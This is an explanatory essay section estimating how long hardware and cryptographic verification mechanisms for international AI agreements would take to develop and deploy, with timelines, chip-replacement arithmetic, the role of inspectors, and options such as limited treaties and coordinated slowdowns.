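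Some political measures on AI have very short deadlines, and others have none. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on three Senate proposals (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

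*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals and rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because it would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028, just as the two-year deadline ran out.

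The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the same summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. None of this limits anyone's computing, so the two governments don't yet have a rule that these technologies could verify.

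### Adding up the remaining work

The time until a mechanism is ready can be written as a sum:

arrival time = remaining research + hardening + building + installation

Hardening means having skilled people attack the mechanism and fixing the weaknesses they find. Building means turning the design into finished software, or into a chip or device that a factory can make. The timeline starts when somebody funds the work properly, so each year without that funding delays the arrival date by a year. Stages can overlap, which shortens the total time, but a successful attack can send a design back to the first stage.

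| Mechanism | Research | Hardening | Building | Installation | Total years | Ready, if work starts now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested evaluations on existing chips, for a regulator | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 1–3 | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
| Attested evaluations that a rival state could trust | 0.5–1 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 5.5–11 | Mid-2032 to end of 2037 |
| Monitoring devices added to existing data centres | 1–2 | 1–3 | 0.5–1 | 1–3 | 3.5–9 | Mid-2030 to end of 2035 |
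| Cryptographic proof of randomly chosen training steps | 3–6 | 2–5 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 7–15 | End of 2033 to end of 2041 |
| Cryptographic proof of every training step | 5–22 | 2–5 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 8–30 | End of 2034 to 2056 |

These ranges are rough judgements based on the five histories. Nearly all are shorter than the 20-year base rate because the technology already partly exists and the table assumes that money and cooperation are available.

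Attested evaluations for a regulator arrive first because Nvidia already sells chips with the necessary features. Those chips are still vulnerable to the memory attacks described earlier, a weakness that a regulator might tolerate but a rival state would not. The verification in the second row therefore needs redesigned chips, which data centres would then have to buy, so most of the time needed is for building and installing them.

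For monitoring devices, hardening and installation take the longest. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo and Lucid Computing, 2026) describes two current projects. Amodo is building a pilot system with network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. One rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, so finishing the remaining research in a year would be fast.

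Fitting the devices shouldn't take long. If two people need two hours per server, the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 chips would take 50,000 person-hours, which a hundred technicians could finish in about three months. Five million chips would take 1,250 person-years. Manufacturing enough devices and getting permission to enter the buildings would probably take longer than fitting them.

Research is the longest stage for both kinds of cryptographic proof. The three years in the fourth row come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of 36 months for a proof of concept, and the range in the last row comes from the overhead formula. If AI made the research three times as fast, a proof of sampled steps would take 5 to 11 years instead of 7 to 15. It would still miss a two-year deadline because of the time the other stages take.

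Only attested evaluations for a regulator could meet the two-year deadline, if most of the work goes well. Monitoring devices could meet the five-year deadline at the fast end of their range and should comfortably meet the ten-year one. The other three mechanisms miss the five-year deadline even at the fast end of their ranges, but could meet the ten-year one if the work goes better than average.

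Christiano's estimate also gives a rough chance that each mechanism arrives in time. If his one in three chance of superintelligence applied every year, which is an extrapolation he doesn't make, the chance that nobody has built it after t years would be (2/3)ᵗ. That is 67% at one year, the earliest that attested evaluations could be ready, 24% at three and a half years, the earliest for monitoring devices, and 6% at seven years, the earliest for proof of sampled steps. Monitoring devices look much more useful under a longer forecast such as Cotra's, since the fastest version would arrive in 2030, before or around the time she expects AI research to be automated.

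### How quickly new chips replace old ones

The previous section's estimate of how fast new chips spread can be extended to any growth rate. If the world's AI computing grows by a factor g each year, every new chip carries the mechanism and nobody retires an old one, the old chips' share of the total after t years is 1/gᵗ. The rest is covered:

covered share = 1 − 1/gᵗ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table compares that rate with two slower ones.

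| Years after the new chips go on sale | 1.65-fold a year | 2.25-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 | 63% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 78% | 91% | 97% |
| 4 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

At Epoch's rate, covering nine tenths of the world's computing would take two years, less than the four Ansari allows. But the number of old chips stays the same. If they are five million H100s, they could still simultaneously carry out fifty of the 10²⁶-operation runs discussed earlier, even when 99% of the world's computing is covered.

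With computing growing 3.3-fold a year, delaying the new chips by two years also means that owners buy almost ten times as much uncovered computing before the chips arrive. The covered share would then rise as quickly as it would have without the delay, but the uncovered stock would be much larger at the start.

### A forecast of wide deployment between 2032 and 2037

A forecast posted on the online forum LessWrong in early 2026 uses a similar sum for hardware-enabled mechanisms, the features in or beside AI chips that report on their use or limit it. It adds up like this:

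1. It takes from the CNAS report an estimate of four to eight years to develop chips that could withstand tampering by a state. This is longer than CNAS's better-known range of 18 months to four years because the protection has to be stronger.
2. It subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, which leaves three to seven.
3. It adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, for a total of six to twelve.

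Counting from early 2026, this estimate puts wide deployment between 2032 and 2037, although twelve years would end in 2038. Waiting for governments to write a policy first adds about a year. A weaker version, with occasional inspections and tamper-evident devices fitted to existing servers, takes three to eight years, arriving between about 2029 and 2033.

The forecast's assumptions are explicit, so other people can check them. Its replacement time starts from how long factories would need to make as much computing power as major data centres already have. If the total grows 1.65-fold a year, it would double in 1.4 years, and the new chips would then provide only half of it. The forecast then allows three to five years to account for delivery, installation and slower production. This fits the formula above much better, since it gives coverage of 78 to 92%.

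The figure of 1.65 comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, where it describes growth in the number of chips made. The scenario's figure for growth in computing power, which also counts improvements in each chip, was about 2.25. With the higher figure, three years would cover 91%, so the forecast probably somewhat overestimates how long installation would take.

The forecast probably underestimates how long development will take. It subtracts a year for recent progress, which is hard to justify because it also reports that work on FlexHEG had stalled by early 2026, with no active projects. Its dates are what would be feasible if chip makers cooperated and funding were plentiful from the start, but neither happened in 2026. Starting in early 2027 instead moves the range to 2033–2039, before adding the year for policy. The forecast also assumes that development ends, but researchers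 were still breaking AMD's protected virtual machines five years after the chips went on sale.

Its political guesses have held up better. It gave roughly a 20% chance that location checks for exported chips would go into the US annual defence bill, and lawmakers agreed to this in December 2026. It also gave a 15% chance of a US–China treaty using such hardware by 2030, rising to 30% if tamper-evident devices were available by 2029. Those two numbers are intuitions, but they reflect an assumption found in many proposals, that working tools would make a treaty more likely.

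### Using inspectors until the technology is ready

People with physical access can substitute for some missing technology. An inspector beside a server doesn't need it to produce a signed statement of its location, and can seal its case, count its chips and trace its cables. Checking compliance with some rules takes hardly any technology. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws at least 70 megawatts when busy and very little when off, so inspectors with a power meter can confirm that it has shut down. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site, allowing for shifts and holidays, so 50 sites would need about 500.

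David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on for permitted work. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips waste $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. Monitoring devices that let just one such site reopen a year earlier would save more than most verification research programmes could spend.

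Inspectors are much less useful once the chips are running. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computation leaves no physical trace, so an inspector can't tell whether a chip has been serving customers or training a forbidden model. They also see no good way to decide how often inspectors should visit. Nuclear inspectors can work out a country's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for a bomb, and visit at shorter intervals. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

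States may also refuse to let inspectors in. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses an enemy could use in a war. Daley adds that AI makes this worse. Better analysis software lets an inspector detect more cheating from the same records but also infer more secrets, so the inspected state has more reason to withhold the records.

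This objection is weaker for a pause than for monitored operation. An inspector in a switched-off building can learn how many chips there are and how the owner connected them, but can't observe a model at work. States could also start with commercial data centres, whose layout is less sensitive than a military site's. Military sites would remain a gap, and a government that planned to cheat would use them. Inspectors can therefore replace immature technology for a shutdown of known sites, if both governments want the shutdown enough to let inspectors in.

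### Starting before there is a treaty

Suppose two governments sign an agreement at the end of 2029, and monitoring devices take three and a half years to prepare. If work starts now, the devices will be ready about six months after the signing. If work starts only at the signing, they will be ready in mid-2033, and the parties will have to rely on inspectors or keep chips idle for three more years.

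Many people now recommend starting early. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) applies lessons from nuclear verification to AI, including preparing the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that any US government project to build highly capable AI should include a team that develops tools for possible agreements. Amodo and Lucid report that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

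Nuclear history offers some encouragement. Amodo and Lucid point to Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests that began in 1959, four years before the first test ban treaty. They also cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. But starting early doesn't guarantee a treaty. Governments have studied how to identify warheads since 1967, and no treaty uses the equipment yet. Daley argues more generally that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

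Developers who start early can also build tools for the wrong rule. Amodo and Lucid want governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules while others fit only one. A network tap that helps confirm a training run can't help confirm which model answered a question inside a single server. Until the terms of an agreement are clearer, general tools such as taps, power meters and secure ways to wipe a chip's memory are a safer investment.

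Joint research could prevent a dispute over who supplies the equipment, like the one that held up the warhead-checking box. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has contributors from China, the United States and the United Kingdom, examines how China and the United States could develop mechanisms that both trust. It treats human oversight, proofs about the computing, and monitoring of the infrastructure as complementary approaches, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Joint work would probably be slower at first than work by one side, but could avoid years of mutual examination later.

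Devices fitted to existing servers deserve priority because they cover the chips that the installation formula leaves out and don't have to wait for a new generation of chips. However, the inspected state controls the building where they sit, so it could tamper with them. Seals and surprise visits can make tampering riskier, but then the devices require the same physical access as inspectors. A state that rejects all inspectors would probably reject the devices too.

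### Promising only what others can check

Governments can also limit an agreement to what existing tools can verify. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments of the time couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Later that year the two countries settled for a treaty that didn't ban underground tests, which Daley notes were the kind that required intrusive inspection.

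The treaty came quickly, but it left a gap that let both countries keep testing underground for decades. An AI agreement that covered only large, visible training runs would likewise push developers towards smaller clusters, training spread across sites and improvements that need less computing. Those gaps would grow as better algorithms steadily reduce the computing that a dangerous model requires.

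Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size. Neither has to stop, but each gets some warning of what the other is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact to go further, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The warning signs could start with things people can check now, such as a site's power use and chip count. Brakes are harder because each side would have to confirm that the other had applied them. Shutting down named data centres is the only brake that inspectors could already verify.

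A declaration rule also depends on how well undeclared runs can be detected. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 70% chance of noticing a large hidden run before it finishes. That might be enough if the rule is meant to provide warning, since a missed declaration reduces the time to prepare. It would be much less reassuring if one hidden run could give its owner a permanent lead. Daley therefore expects the agreement to be plausible only while both sides doubt that a temporary lead would last.

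### Slowing AI to gain time

Delaying the deadline helps as much as finishing the technology sooner. If superintelligence is two years away at the present pace, halving the pace would leave four years, just enough time to develop the fastest version of the monitoring devices. The fastest version of proof of sampled training steps would take seven years, so AI progress would have to slow by a factor of 3.5. The slowdown would also reduce AI's help with the research, which would offset some of the benefit, but hardening, building and installation depend less on that help.

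The public might support a slowdown in AI development. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But he argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, because its rivals can carry on. A slowdown is supposed to buy time to develop verification technology, but one between two rivals has to be verified from its first day, years before that technology is ready. Until then, the slowdown would have to rely on inspectors and shutdowns.

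China also has to want the deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they would also give it a reason to distrust American chips and the attestations they sign. The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Ord expects the danger to become more visible if AI improves gradually, and thinks people dismiss verification too quickly given that location-aware chips and physical inspections are available.

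Even a successful slowdown might leave little time by ordinary standards. Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI together and spread its power widely. Under that plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about it, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Verification teams would have until then to finish hardening and installing their devices, while the governments and companies they depend on went through very rapid economic change.
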